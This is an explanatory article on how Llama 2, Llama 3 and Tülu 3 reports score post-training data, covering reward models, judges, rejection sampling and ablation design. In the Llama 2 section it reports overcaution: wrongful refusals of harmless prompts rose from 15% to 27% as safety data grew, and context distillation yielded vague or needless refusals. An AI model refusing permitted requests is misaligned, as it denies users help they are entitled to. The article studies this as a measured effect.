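# How open language-model reports score the quality and difficulty of post-training data

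## What gets scored in post-training and what a score decides

Developers build a language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. The pretrained model can continue any passage, but it makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards to turn the model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It takes far less data, typically hundreds of thousands to a few million examples, so developers can be selective. They score the data, estimating how good an answer is or how hard a question is, and use the scores to decide whether to train on an example once, several times or not at all.

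Meta's Llama, NVIDIA's Nemotron, and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu and OLMo all came with long reports on how their developers scored post-training data. Testing whether the scoring helped requires a second model that went through the same training without the scoring step.

### The three stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Each training example is a prompt with an answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. The prompt does not count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes setting the loss on prompt tokens to zero. The answers can come from paid annotators, older public datasets or a stronger model. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting annotations at 27,540, while Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used 939,344 prompts, many of them with answers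 from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Preference training takes pairs: one prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The pairs can train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Training maximises

log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where y_c is the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores then translates into a probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model π on the pairs themselves, maximising

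log σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

with π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and β a constant. Each ratio measures how much likelier an answer has become since then, so the objective grows when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Lambert and colleagues used 271,409 pairs for their model with 8 billion parameters.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training. Each answer earns a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The reward can come from a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term Lambert and colleagues introduced, a program checks the answer and returns a fixed reward if it is correct (10 in their runs) and zero otherwise. Their data for this stage was 29,946 prompts, each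 with a checker. Because the answers do not exist until training starts, a developer can score only the prompts and checkers beforehand.

### The scorers

Human raters are the oldest scorers and the most expensive. For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two variants of the model, picked the better one, and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way, more than most developers could pay for.

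A reward model learns from such comparisons and then scores new answers using very little compute. It predicts the raters' choices imperfectly. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with the human choice on 63.2% of held-out helpfulness pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A model judge is an ordinary language model with instructions to rate or compare answers. In the Tülu 3 pipeline, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen answer, and one picked at random from the answers with lower means became the rejected answer.

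Programs can score only what a fixed rule can check. Tülu 3's checkers compare the final number in a maths solution with the reference answer, or test whether a reply has the three paragraphs the prompt asked for. These checks don't depend on taste, but a maths solution with bad reasoning still passes if its final number is correct.

Reward models and judges tend to score longer answers higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects the published evidence, including crowdsourced human preferences in which controlling for length changes the ranking of models. The size of the bias varies. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Score and length correlated at only 0.31, and the chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. Filtering by such a score therefore also filters by length to some degree.

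### How hard a prompt is

A quality score belongs to an answer. A difficulty score belongs to a prompt, and developers estimate it in several ways.

One way to score the complexity of requests is to count the user's intentions. *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to tag each request in a collection of public datasets with the things the user wanted. A request for code that also specifies the output format and error handling gets more tags than a plain request for code. Merging near-duplicates left about 6,600 distinct tags, and the paper defines a dataset's complexity as the average number of tags per request. GPT-4 found no wrong tag in 96.1% of 2,000 sampled cases. The tag count measures how much a user asks for, which may not match how hard the request is. A one-line olympiad problem can have a single intention, although maths and coding datasets did score fairly high.

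A more direct method is to have a language model judge read the prompt and rate it on a scale, say from easy to hard. This is quick, but the rating depends only on the prompt's wording, since nobody has tried to solve it.

To compute a pass rate, a developer samples K answers from a model, checks each one, and takes the share that is correct. Six correct answers out of eight give a pass rate of 75%, but a weaker model might get 10% on the same prompt, so the number means little unless the model is named. Pass rate is also noisy when K is small. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). A rule that discards prompts with a pass rate of zero, on the theory that the reference answer must be wrong, will therefore also discard many that are merely hard. Pass rate also requires a checker, which limits it mostly to maths,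 code and verifiable instructions.

### Filtering as weighted imitation

For SFT, every one of these scores ends up in the same place, the loss. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model assigns to answer y given prompt x. Then training minimises

L = −Σ_i w_i log π(y_i|x_i)

where i runs over the examples and w_i is the weight of example i. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1, as *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) spells out in its own version of the formula. An example with weight 2 pulls on the model twice as hard, and an example with weight 0 does not pull at all.

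A quality filter is a threshold on the weights:

w_i = 1 if score(x_i, y_i) > t, and w_i = 0 otherwise.

*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) defines its filter this way, with a reward model as the scorer. It also tests a softer rule, w_i = exp(R_i/β), where R_i is the reward rescaled to a mean of zero. With β = 5 and most rewards between −2.5 and 2.5, most of the soft weights fall between about 0.6 and 1.65, whereas the filter, at t = 0, deletes every answer that scores below average. Filtering is crude because it gives an answer slightly above the threshold the same weight as the best one in the pool and discards an answer slightly below it.

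Filtering with the reward model, the cruder method, did no worse than soft weighting in the experiment. GPT-4 gave the filtered model an average score of 6.05 and the softly weighted one 5.62, but it gave plain SFT 6.45, so by that measure neither use of the reward model helped. Human raters, reading answers to 160 prompts, ranked the filtered model above plain SFT, so the two evaluations disagree on whether filtering helps.

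Best of K, or rejection sampling, is another way to set the weights. The model writes K answers to a prompt, and the highest-scoring answer gets weight 1 while the others get weight 0. Meta did this for Llama 2 with its reward models. Answers are compared only with other answers to the same prompt, so every prompt keeps exactly one, even when all K are bad. A score threshold, by contrast, can remove every answer to a hard prompt and so shift the dataset towards easy prompts.

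Repeating an example gives it a weight above 1. Lambert and colleagues wrote answers to 24 prompts by hand and used them as 240 examples, which gives each a weight of 10. They also drew 50,000 prompts from a maths collection of 21,972,791, which gives an average weight of about 0.002. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) describes the weights of single tokens in the same way, where a token with weight 0 is ignored, one with a weight between 0 and 1 is downsampled, and one with a weight above 1 is upsampled.

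*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains the danger of giving bad answers a negative weight to push the model away from them. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss can fall forever as the model drives one bad answer's probability towards zero. Dropping the answer instead keeps the objective bounded and training stable.

Training answers can receive different weights even when nobody has scored them. Take two answers with n₁ and n₂ tokens and total losses l₁ and l₂. A developer can average the loss over tokens, (l₁ + l₂)/(n₁ + n₂), or over examples, (l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂)/2. Averaging over tokens gives a 1,000-token answer ten times the weight of a 100-token answer, while averaging over examples gives them equal weight. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used training library switched between these averages depending on how it split up a batch. They chose to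 weight every token equally, which generally did better on their early data mixtures.

Weights can also change during training. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* argues for giving less weight to prompts the model has already mastered, so difficulty is measured relative to the model at that moment. *TailSFT* (2026), applied to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, instead drops a share of the already-fitted examples from the loss at each step.

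### Answer, prompt, pair, dataset

A score can act on four levels, and the phrase "we filtered for quality" in a report may refer to any of them. Scoring answers changes what the model imitates but can leave the set of prompts unchanged. Scoring prompts removes a prompt and everything attached to it or, in reinforcement learning, decides which problems the model trains on.

For preference pairs, the score determines which answer is chosen and which is rejected, and it can also determine whether the gap between them is wide enough for the pair to be worth learning from. Touvron and colleagues used the size of the gap in training their reward models, with a loss that sets a wider margin between the two scores when annotators had marked one answer "significantly better".

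A decision about a whole dataset covers thousands of examples. Lambert and colleagues made many of their decisions at this level. They reviewed public datasets by hand, trained models on candidate mixtures, and kept the mixtures whose models did best on their development benchmarks. Scoring a mixture this way requires a full training run, which takes far more compute than a judge's rating but comes much closer to measuring what the developer wants to know.

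### What an ablation has to hold fixed

An ablation compares training runs that differ in one choice. An ablation of a filter uses the same base model, training recipe and benchmarks with and without the filter. But switching on a filter also changes other things, which complicates the comparison.

Filtering changes the amount of data. Lambert and colleagues found that their models kept improving on average as they trained on larger slices of the SFT mix, so a filter that halves the data has to make up for the lost examples. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares a filtered pool of about 1.1 million examples with a minimally processed pool of about 2.1 million, so its comparison doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of size. A random sample of the same size as the filtered set would be a cleaner control.

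Random samples are hard to beat. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected sets of 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each set, and averaged the results over seven benchmarks.

| How they picked the 10,000 examples | Average of seven benchmarks | AlpacaEval only |
|---|---|---|
| At random, balanced across sources (three draws) | 42.2 | 33.2 |
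| Highest loss under the base model | 34.2 | 4.3 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Similarity to sample questions from the target benchmark | 46.4 | 42.3 |

IFD scores an example by comparing the model's loss on the answer with and without the prompt. Averaged across benchmarks, it does worse than random selection. But it beats every other method tested on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark scored by a model, so a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have adopted it. Selection by similarity beat random selection, and its lead grew when the pool grew to 5.8 million examples.

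Other studies make random selection look even stronger. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024), no method for picking 10,000 examples beat five random draws by a statistically significant margin. *Chasing Random* (2024) adds a stricter control that samples only from examples that no selection strategy had picked. In a *MetaCurate* (2026) test with just 200 records of coding agents at work, random selection scored 58.7, a rule-based filter 59.8 and a language-model filter 58.8, each with an error of about a point.

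Scores also vary with the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter SFT model with three seeds and got averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. At that size, a one-point gain from a filter can't be distinguished from chance with only one run with the filter and one without. Their 8-billion-parameter model varied much less, with averages from five seeds falling within a range of 0.3.

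*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) found that a Llama 2 model trained on the 1,000 longest examples of a public dataset beat one trained on 1,000 examples with top quality scores from GPT-3.5, with both GPT-4 and PaLM 2 as judges. The winning model also wrote the longest answers. If both the filter and the final judge favour length, the measured gain may come mostly from verbosity, so the control sample should match the filtered one in length or the benchmark should correct for it.

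A good final model doesn't show whether filtering its training data helped. Lambert and colleagues trained two base models of similar size on the same SFT data. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B then scored 31.5 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. The choice of base model alone made a difference of about 18 points, which would hide the effect of a filter that raised or lowered the score by one point. Touvron and colleagues credit a change in how they pooled sampled answers with "considerable enhancements in performance" but give no figures. They may well be right, but the claim is unsupported without a side-by-side comparison of runs with and without the change.

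### Who can run the missing comparison

Meta released the Llama 2 models but not the 1.4 million human comparisons, so an outsider can measure how good the chat model is but cannot retrain it with one scoring step removed. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute published the checkpoint after each stage, the SFT and preference data, the training code and the evaluation suite, so an outsider with enough computing power can change one ingredient and train again.

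Ivison and colleagues went back to the sources behind the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 mixtures, undid the downsampling, and let automated methods choose from the whole pool. The 326,000 examples picked by their similarity-based method did better than the mixture that people had curated for Tülu 2. They could do this because the sources were public. Undoing a filter requires the discarded examples, which a released training set doesn't include. If a company scored private data or threw away its own model's failed answers, the released dataset may not be enough to rerun the selection.

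## Llama 2: ranking sampled answers with a reward model

Meta developed Llama 2 between January and July 2023. It fine-tuned the chat models first on answers people had written, then on answers the model had generated and a reward model had ranked.

### From writing answers to comparing them

Meta began SFT with public instruction data but found much of the third-party material too poor and too uniform for training a dialogue model. It then paid vendors whose annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers, and trained on their 27,540 annotations instead of millions of third-party examples. Meta writes that results "notably improved" but gives no benchmark score to support this. The swap also changed both the source of the data and its size. Meta does not report a run on 27,540 examples drawn at random from the third-party data, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

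People did all the scoring at this stage. Would-be annotators had to pass four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers, and their choices had to match those of Meta's own team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Content managers then read the finished annotations, approved the good ones, fixed small problems and rejected the rest with written feedback. Touvron and colleagues report that data from different vendors led to markedly different models, but they give no figures for this or for the share of annotations rejected.

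Meta's researchers went through 180 examples by hand, comparing the annotator's answer with one sampled from the SFT model, and were surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive. They don't report how often the model's answer was better, or whether the readers knew which answer was which. This check led Meta to move annotation effort from writing answers to choosing between them. Touvron and colleagues also give a reason for the change that doesn't depend on the 180 examples. Annotators vary a lot as writers, and a model that imitates them learns their bad answers along with their good ones, but people can recognise a better answer than they could write.

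### Two reward models

The 1.4 million comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 pairs to 249,356. Annotators started with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones. Meta checked this progression by scoring sampled answers with a reward model. The median and maximum scores fell from batch to batch, which suggested that the prompts were getting harder. These scores give a rough measure of difficulty for whole batches, and Meta doesn't describe using them to drop prompts.

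Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals can conflict. In an example from the appendix, an answer explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Each reward model started as a copy of a chat model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number.

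The loss extends the pairwise formula from the previous section with a margin m:

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m )

Without a margin, the loss is 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) when the two answers score the same, and it falls as the chosen answer scores higher than the other. With m = 3, the chosen answer must score 3 points higher for the loss to fall to 0.69. Meta tried a small scale for m (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large one (3, 2, 1 and 0), both ordered from the clearest preferences to near-ties.

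The margin did get an ablation. The figures are the percentages of held-out helpfulness pairs on which the reward model agreed with the annotator.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

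The margin helps by at most 1.6 points, on the clearest pairs, and by about half a point overall. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch, so each overall figure has a sampling error of at least 0.4 points, but the comparison between the three models is more precise because all three were tested on the same pairs. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes. Touvron and colleagues flag this as a concern for reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward matters. The shift matters less when the reward model only picks the best of several answers, because only their order counts.

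The result was clearer in a second ablation, where Meta added a loss term that trained the safety model on annotators' labels of whether each answer was safe. Accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but at a cutoff of 0.5, the model caught 90.4% of unsafe answers, up from 73.0%.

Meta also filtered the safety data without testing the filter. It removed every pair in which its annotators had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. The safety model therefore wasn't trained on any of the annotators' choices that contradicted this belief. The mix of Meta's comparisons and public preference datasets is also hard to assess, because it was based on "extensive experimentation" that the paper doesn't show.

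The final helpfulness model matched annotators' preferences on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of near-ties. On safety data, the safety model's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 55.3% across the same four categories. GPT-4, prompted to choose between the two answers, matched annotators on 58.6% of all the helpfulness pairs, compared with 63.2% for Meta's model. The reward model is only slightly better than chance on near-ties, but annotators also agree with each other less on them.

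Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on pairs where one answer is clearly better matters most for the chat model. That seems right for throwing out bad answers. Picking the single best of many answers also requires comparing the last few contenders, which are likely to be close in quality. The reward model will often choose wrongly among them, but because they are so close, these mistakes do little harm.

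### Rejection sampling, step by step

Meta trained successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), in a loop:

1. Sample K answers to each prompt from the newest 70-billion-parameter chat model.
2. Pick each prompt's winner with the best reward model available at the time.
3. Fine-tune on the winners, much as in SFT.
4. Collect new human comparisons on the new model's answers, update the reward models and start again.

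The reward model needs new comparisons because it gets less accurate on answers unlike those it trained on, and the chat model's answers change with every round.

Meta used only rejection sampling up to RLHF-V4. After that, it also applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to the rejection-sampled model. PPO samples one answer per prompt and updates the model as it goes, while rejection sampling draws all its answers from a fixed model before any training starts. Meta also used rejection sampling for Llama 3.

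Touvron and colleagues plot scores for up to 100 samples but don't report K, the number of answers they sampled per prompt in training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) does report the settings for its own version, which picks the best of 32 answers and collects 2,048 of these best answers in each round.

Only the 70B model generated candidate answers. Meta trained the smaller chat models on the ones the reward model ranked highest, so they learned from a stronger model's answers as well as from the reward model's selection. A 7B model trained on randomly chosen answers from the 70B model might have gained much of the same benefit. Meta left the effect of this distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) for future work.

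### The rhymes that went missing

For the first three versions, Meta chose the highest-scoring answers only from the latest round of samples, so RLHF-V3 trained only on answers from RLHF-V2. Scores kept rising, but researchers reading the outputs noticed that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

A reward model that gives little weight to rhyme could cause this. An unrhymed poem would score highest among the sampled answers, the next model would be trained on it, and that model would write the candidates for the following round. Meta didn't trace the cause, so this explanation is a guess. The average score didn't help find the problem, because poems are a small share of the prompts.

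To fix this, Meta added top-scoring answers from all earlier rounds to the pool. It reports an improvement but gives no figures, and the effect is hard to isolate because the reward models and prompts also changed between versions. A clean test would train the next version twice from the same starting point, once on only the latest top-scoring answers and once on the full pool, and compare how often the two models rhyme. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* uses a similar remedy, along with other methods to reduce forgetting. It collects best-of-32 answers from throughout the training run, then fine-tunes the original checkpoint on them.

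### How much the best of K can gain

To show the benefit of rejection sampling, Touvron and colleagues plot the maximum and median reward among N sampled answers, with N running from 1 to 100. The median stays flat while the maximum climbs, and they interpret the gap as the potential gain from training on the best answer. But the maximum tends to rise with more samples even if the scores are pure noise. Because the gap is measured in the reward model's own scores, the plot doesn't show how much of it reflects better answers.

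A simple model gives an idea. The calculation is an illustration added here and does not come from Meta. Suppose that the score and the true quality of an answer are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and the two have a correlation ρ. Let σ be the standard deviation of quality among answers to one prompt. An answer whose score is z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρσz above average. Best of K picks the answer with the largest z, so

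expected gain in quality = ρσ · E[max of K]

where E[max of K] is the average largest value among K independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| K | E[max of K] | Gain if ρ = 0.4 | Gain if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62σ | 1.23σ |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.82σ | 1.63σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00σ | 2.01σ |

The second column also gives the gain in the score itself, measured in standard deviations of the score. At ρ = 0.4, the score gain is two and a half times the quality gain. Going from 10 samples to 100 takes ten times the compute and raises both gains by about 63%.

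Meta's accuracy figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.4 between the reward model's score and true quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) links a reward model's accuracy on pairs to its losses under best-of-K selection by treating the score as true reward plus normal noise. Under the same assumption, accuracy on random pairs equals 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the helpfulness model's 63.2% gives ρ ≈ 0.40. This estimate could be too low, because annotators' mistakes reduce the measured accuracy. It could also be too high, because Meta's test pairs came from two different model variants, and K answers from a single model are probably more alike and so harder to rank.

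Treating rewards as normal variables has some experimental support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70B reward model in place of human judgement and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used the small models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The largest true gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as they derive for choosing among normal variables from limited comparisons. A plain log M curve fits some of their settings about as well, and their judge was a model, so the exact shape isn't settled. Growth in proportion to M fits badly in every setting.

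If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only 2.4%. Meta observed that reward-model accuracy was still rising with more data, and claimed that a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. Both may be true, but collecting enough comparisons to improve the chat model much could be expensive.

*RAFT* (2023), which uses a similar method, goes beyond Meta's curves by training models at different values of K. Larger K tended to give a higher reward on held-out prompts, but a higher reward doesn't establish higher quality here either. For Llama 2, Meta published no control run trained on a randomly chosen answer from each pool instead of the top-scoring one.

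### When the highest score goes to a bad answer

The simple model has a built-in optimism: more samples always help. This fails if some rare answers get high scores for the wrong reasons.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each and true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its score to 0.64, just above the best answer's 0.62. Score and quality still correlate at about 0.88 over the whole distribution. But best-of-K selects the third answer whenever it is among the K samples, which happens 18% of the time for K = 10, 45% for K = 30 and 87% for K = 100. The expected quality of the selected answer is 0.74 for a single sample, 0.81 for K = 10, 0.67 for K = 30 and 0.47 for K = 100. Best-of-100 is therefore worse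 than a single sample here, even though the reward model's scores correlate with quality much better than Meta's do.

The rise and fall in this artificial example also appears in experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and found that the gold model's score rises and then falls as answers are optimized harder against a weaker scorer, under both best-of-K sampling and reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a winner's curse, in which the top-scoring answer is likely to be one that the scorer overrates, and this becomes more likely as K grows.

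It is unknown how close Llama 2 came to that peak. Choosing the best of 100 answers is mild selection compared with choosing from the 8,192 that Aouad and colleagues sampled. But Meta repeated the procedure over several rounds, with each model writing the candidates for the next, so the selection pressure accumulated. Meta's main protection was collecting new human comparisons in every round, which gave the reward models a chance to learn that a newly common kind of answer was bad.

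A direct check of the reward model would have people rate pools of sampled answers, then see whether the highest-scoring answers are also the highest rated. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind, which uses only the rank of each score and requires labelled outcomes. Average agreement between scores and ratings can't replace this check, because best of K uses only the top of each pool.

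### The safety score as a switch

In the PPO stage, Meta had to combine its two reward models into one reward. The rule was:

reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15; helpfulness score otherwise.

Meta tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. An answer to an untagged prompt gets its helpfulness score unless its safety score is below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe (its precision), but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it (its recall). The other 45% would get their helpfulness scores on untagged prompts. The Ponzi answer, with a safety score of 0.21, would count as 0.98 without a tag and 0.21 with one. The rule therefore depends heavily on the tags. Touvron and colleagues report no training run with a different threshold.

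Meta also used the safety model in a step called context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt, sampled an answer, and fine-tuned the chat model to give that answer without the instruction. This helped when the chat model's original answer to the prompt was bad, but when the original was already good, the new one tended to be vague or to refuse for no reason. Meta therefore kept the new answer only if the safety model scored it above the original.

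The evidence for this gate is a plot of safety scores before and after adding the instruction. Low scores rose a lot and some high scores fell, so keeping only the increases must raise the average score. The plot doesn't show whether the gate made the trained model safer or more useful, and Meta didn't compare models trained with and without it. It is also doubtful that the safety model could screen out needless refusals. In another appendix example, it gave 0.95 to a refusal that the helpfulness model rated at 0.20. That refusal was appropriate, but there is no obvious reason the safety score would be lower for a needless one.

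### The reward model as its own yardstick

Meta also used the reward models to choose between versions of the chat model. At each iteration from V1 to V5, it trained several variants and picked the best based first on their scores under the latest reward models. Human evaluation came later and covered only major versions. A change that taught the chat model to exploit a weakness in a reward model would have counted as progress, unless the newer reward model no longer had that weakness.

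One of Meta's experiments shows that mean reward-model scores can miss a rise in wrongful refusals. Meta trained six models on the same set of about 0.9 million helpfulness examples, plus between 0% and 100% of its roughly 0.1 million safety examples. As safety data increased, the mean safety score rose and the mean helpfulness score stayed flat. Meta also ran a separate refusal classifier on 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and wrongful refusals rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary helpfulness prompts they stayed around 0.05% or less, which is presumably why the helpfulness score didn't move.

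Touvron and colleagues acknowledged this danger, citing Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure), and ran several checks. In the first, three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and average reward rose with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety. This result supports using the reward score to compare answers in general, but the limitation already described for the top of a pool still applies.

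In the second check, Meta scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. It reports no divergence from its own reward models' scores, but gives no figures. Meta had trained its own reward models partly on public preference data, so the two scorers weren't fully independent. The check would miss a shared bias, such as one toward long answers.

Meta's reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as a more independent judge and the two answers presented in random order, the latest version won by a smaller margin, but its win rate was still above 60%. The validation set had 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts.

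Human raters favored Llama 2-Chat less than GPT-4 did as a judge. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters per comparison, the 70B chat model won 36% of the time against ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, for a win rate of about 53% with ties removed. Part of the gap between the human and GPT-4 results may come from the different prompts used. The human set had no coding or reasoning prompts, and agreement between raters was fairly low for this pairing. When Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the ranking step.

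## Llama 3: combining quality scores, difficulty scores and deduplication

Meta released the Llama 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, between April and July 2024. By then, models wrote most of Meta's post-training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta supplemented its reward model with a second check on answer quality, two estimates of difficulty and a step that removes near-duplicates. The paper explains the rules in some detail but gives almost no measurements of their effects.

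### What reaches the pruning steps

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round it collected new human comparisons, trained a reward model, fine-tuned the pretrained model on SFT data and finished with DPO. Annotators again marked on a four-step scale how much better the chosen answer was. This time Meta discarded the pairs in the bottom two steps, "slightly better" and "marginally better", and used only the rest for the reward model and DPO.

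This fits the Llama 2 results, where the reward model did little better than chance on near-ties. Meta doesn't report how many pairs it dropped or how a reward model trained on all the pairs would have performed.

Meta then used rejection sampling on the annotators' prompts, typically drawing 10 to 30 samples per prompt. Under the normal model from the previous section, going from 10 samples to 30 triples the compute and raises the expected gain by about a third. Meta skipped this step for tool use (calls to a search engine or a Python interpreter) because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks, but it doesn't report the scores.

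Meta then combined the winning answers with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data. General English made up 52.7% of the SFT examples, reasoning and tools 21.2%, and code 14.9%. Meta repeated some high-quality sources during training and downsampled others, which gave whole sources weights above or below 1. It doesn't name the sources or their weights.

### Rules and topic labels

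Early rounds of data contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, so Meta wrote rules to remove or modify such examples. For apologies, it identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balanced their share of the dataset, since a model should still apologise sometimes.

In the first model-based step, a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3 8B gave every example a broad topic label, such as "mathematical reasoning", and a narrow one, such as "geometry and trigonometry". The labels were useful for setting the proportions of topics, not for deciding which examples to delete, because they don't measure quality. In each round, Meta adjusted the mix by topic, complexity and quality to improve results on a wide range of benchmarks.

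That tuning was probably the most direct test of the scores against model performance. Meta doesn't publish the mixtures it tried or their results.

### Two signals for quality

For the first quality signal, Meta used the reward model's scores and counted examples in the top quartile as high quality.

Unlike rejection sampling, a quartile cut compares answers to different prompts, and the training loss doesn't make those scores comparable. Add any number f(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score:

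log σ( [r(x, y_c) + f(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + f(x)] ) = log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

The f(x) cancels, so a reward model that gives every answer to a cooking question five extra points fits the human comparisons exactly as well as one that doesn't. In practice the scores probably carry some information across prompts, because one network produces them all. But in Meta's Llama 2 work, scores fell as annotators moved on to harder prompts, which suggests that part of this information is about difficulty. A single cutoff for all the data would then favour easy prompts. Separate cutoffs for each topic would reduce the problem, but Meta doesn't say which it used.

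For the second signal, Meta prompted a Llama 3 checkpoint to rate general English examples on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following, and tone or presentation, and code examples on a two-point scale covering bugs and the user's intention. The scales seem to award one point per criterion. Only examples with the maximum score counted as high quality, so an accurate answer in the wrong tone did not qualify.

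The reward model passes the top quartile of examples, but the judge passes every example it gives the maximum score, which could be 10% of the data or 80%. This affects how to interpret Meta's observation that the two signals had "high disagreement rates". If the judge passes 60% of examples and the reward model passes 25%, they must disagree on at least 35%, however good both are. Without knowing the share the judge passed, it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement was about quality rather than different pass rates.

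### What the union keeps

Meta kept an example if either the reward model or the judge marked it as high quality. Suppose, as an invented case, that 500 of 1,000 examples are good. The reward model marks 250, of which 200 are good, and the judge marks 400, of which 320 are good. Both mark 120 of the same examples, of which 110 are good. Meta's rule would then keep 530 examples, of which 410 are good.

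Recall is the share of all good examples that a rule keeps. Precision is the share of the kept examples that are good.

| Rule (invented numbers) | Kept | Good among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 250 | 200 | 40% | 80% |
| Judge only | 400 | 320 | 64% | 80% |
| Both must mark it (intersection) | 120 | 110 | 22% | 92% |
| Either may mark it (union) | 530 | 410 | 82% | 77% |

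The union keeps nearly four times as many good examples as the intersection, but it also keeps 120 bad ones, compared with 10. The two signals disagree on 410 of the 1,000 examples, close to the 450 expected if their marks were unrelated, yet each has a precision of 80%. Two filters can therefore disagree often and both be useful, with each finding many good examples that the other misses.

Meta says it combined the signals because this gave "the best recall on our internal test set". But a union always has at least as much recall as either of its parts, because it keeps everything they keep. Keeping every example would give 100% recall. The reward model's recall is especially easy to beat because that filter keeps only a quarter of the data. If half the data is good, it can find at most half of the good examples.

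A more informative test would hold the number of kept examples fixed. In the invented case, Meta could lower the judge's threshold until about 530 examples passed, then check whether more or fewer than 410 of them were good. Meta may have run a test like this, since "combining" could cover rules other than the union. It doesn't report the recall or precision, describe the test set, or say who labelled it.

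### Why aim for recall?

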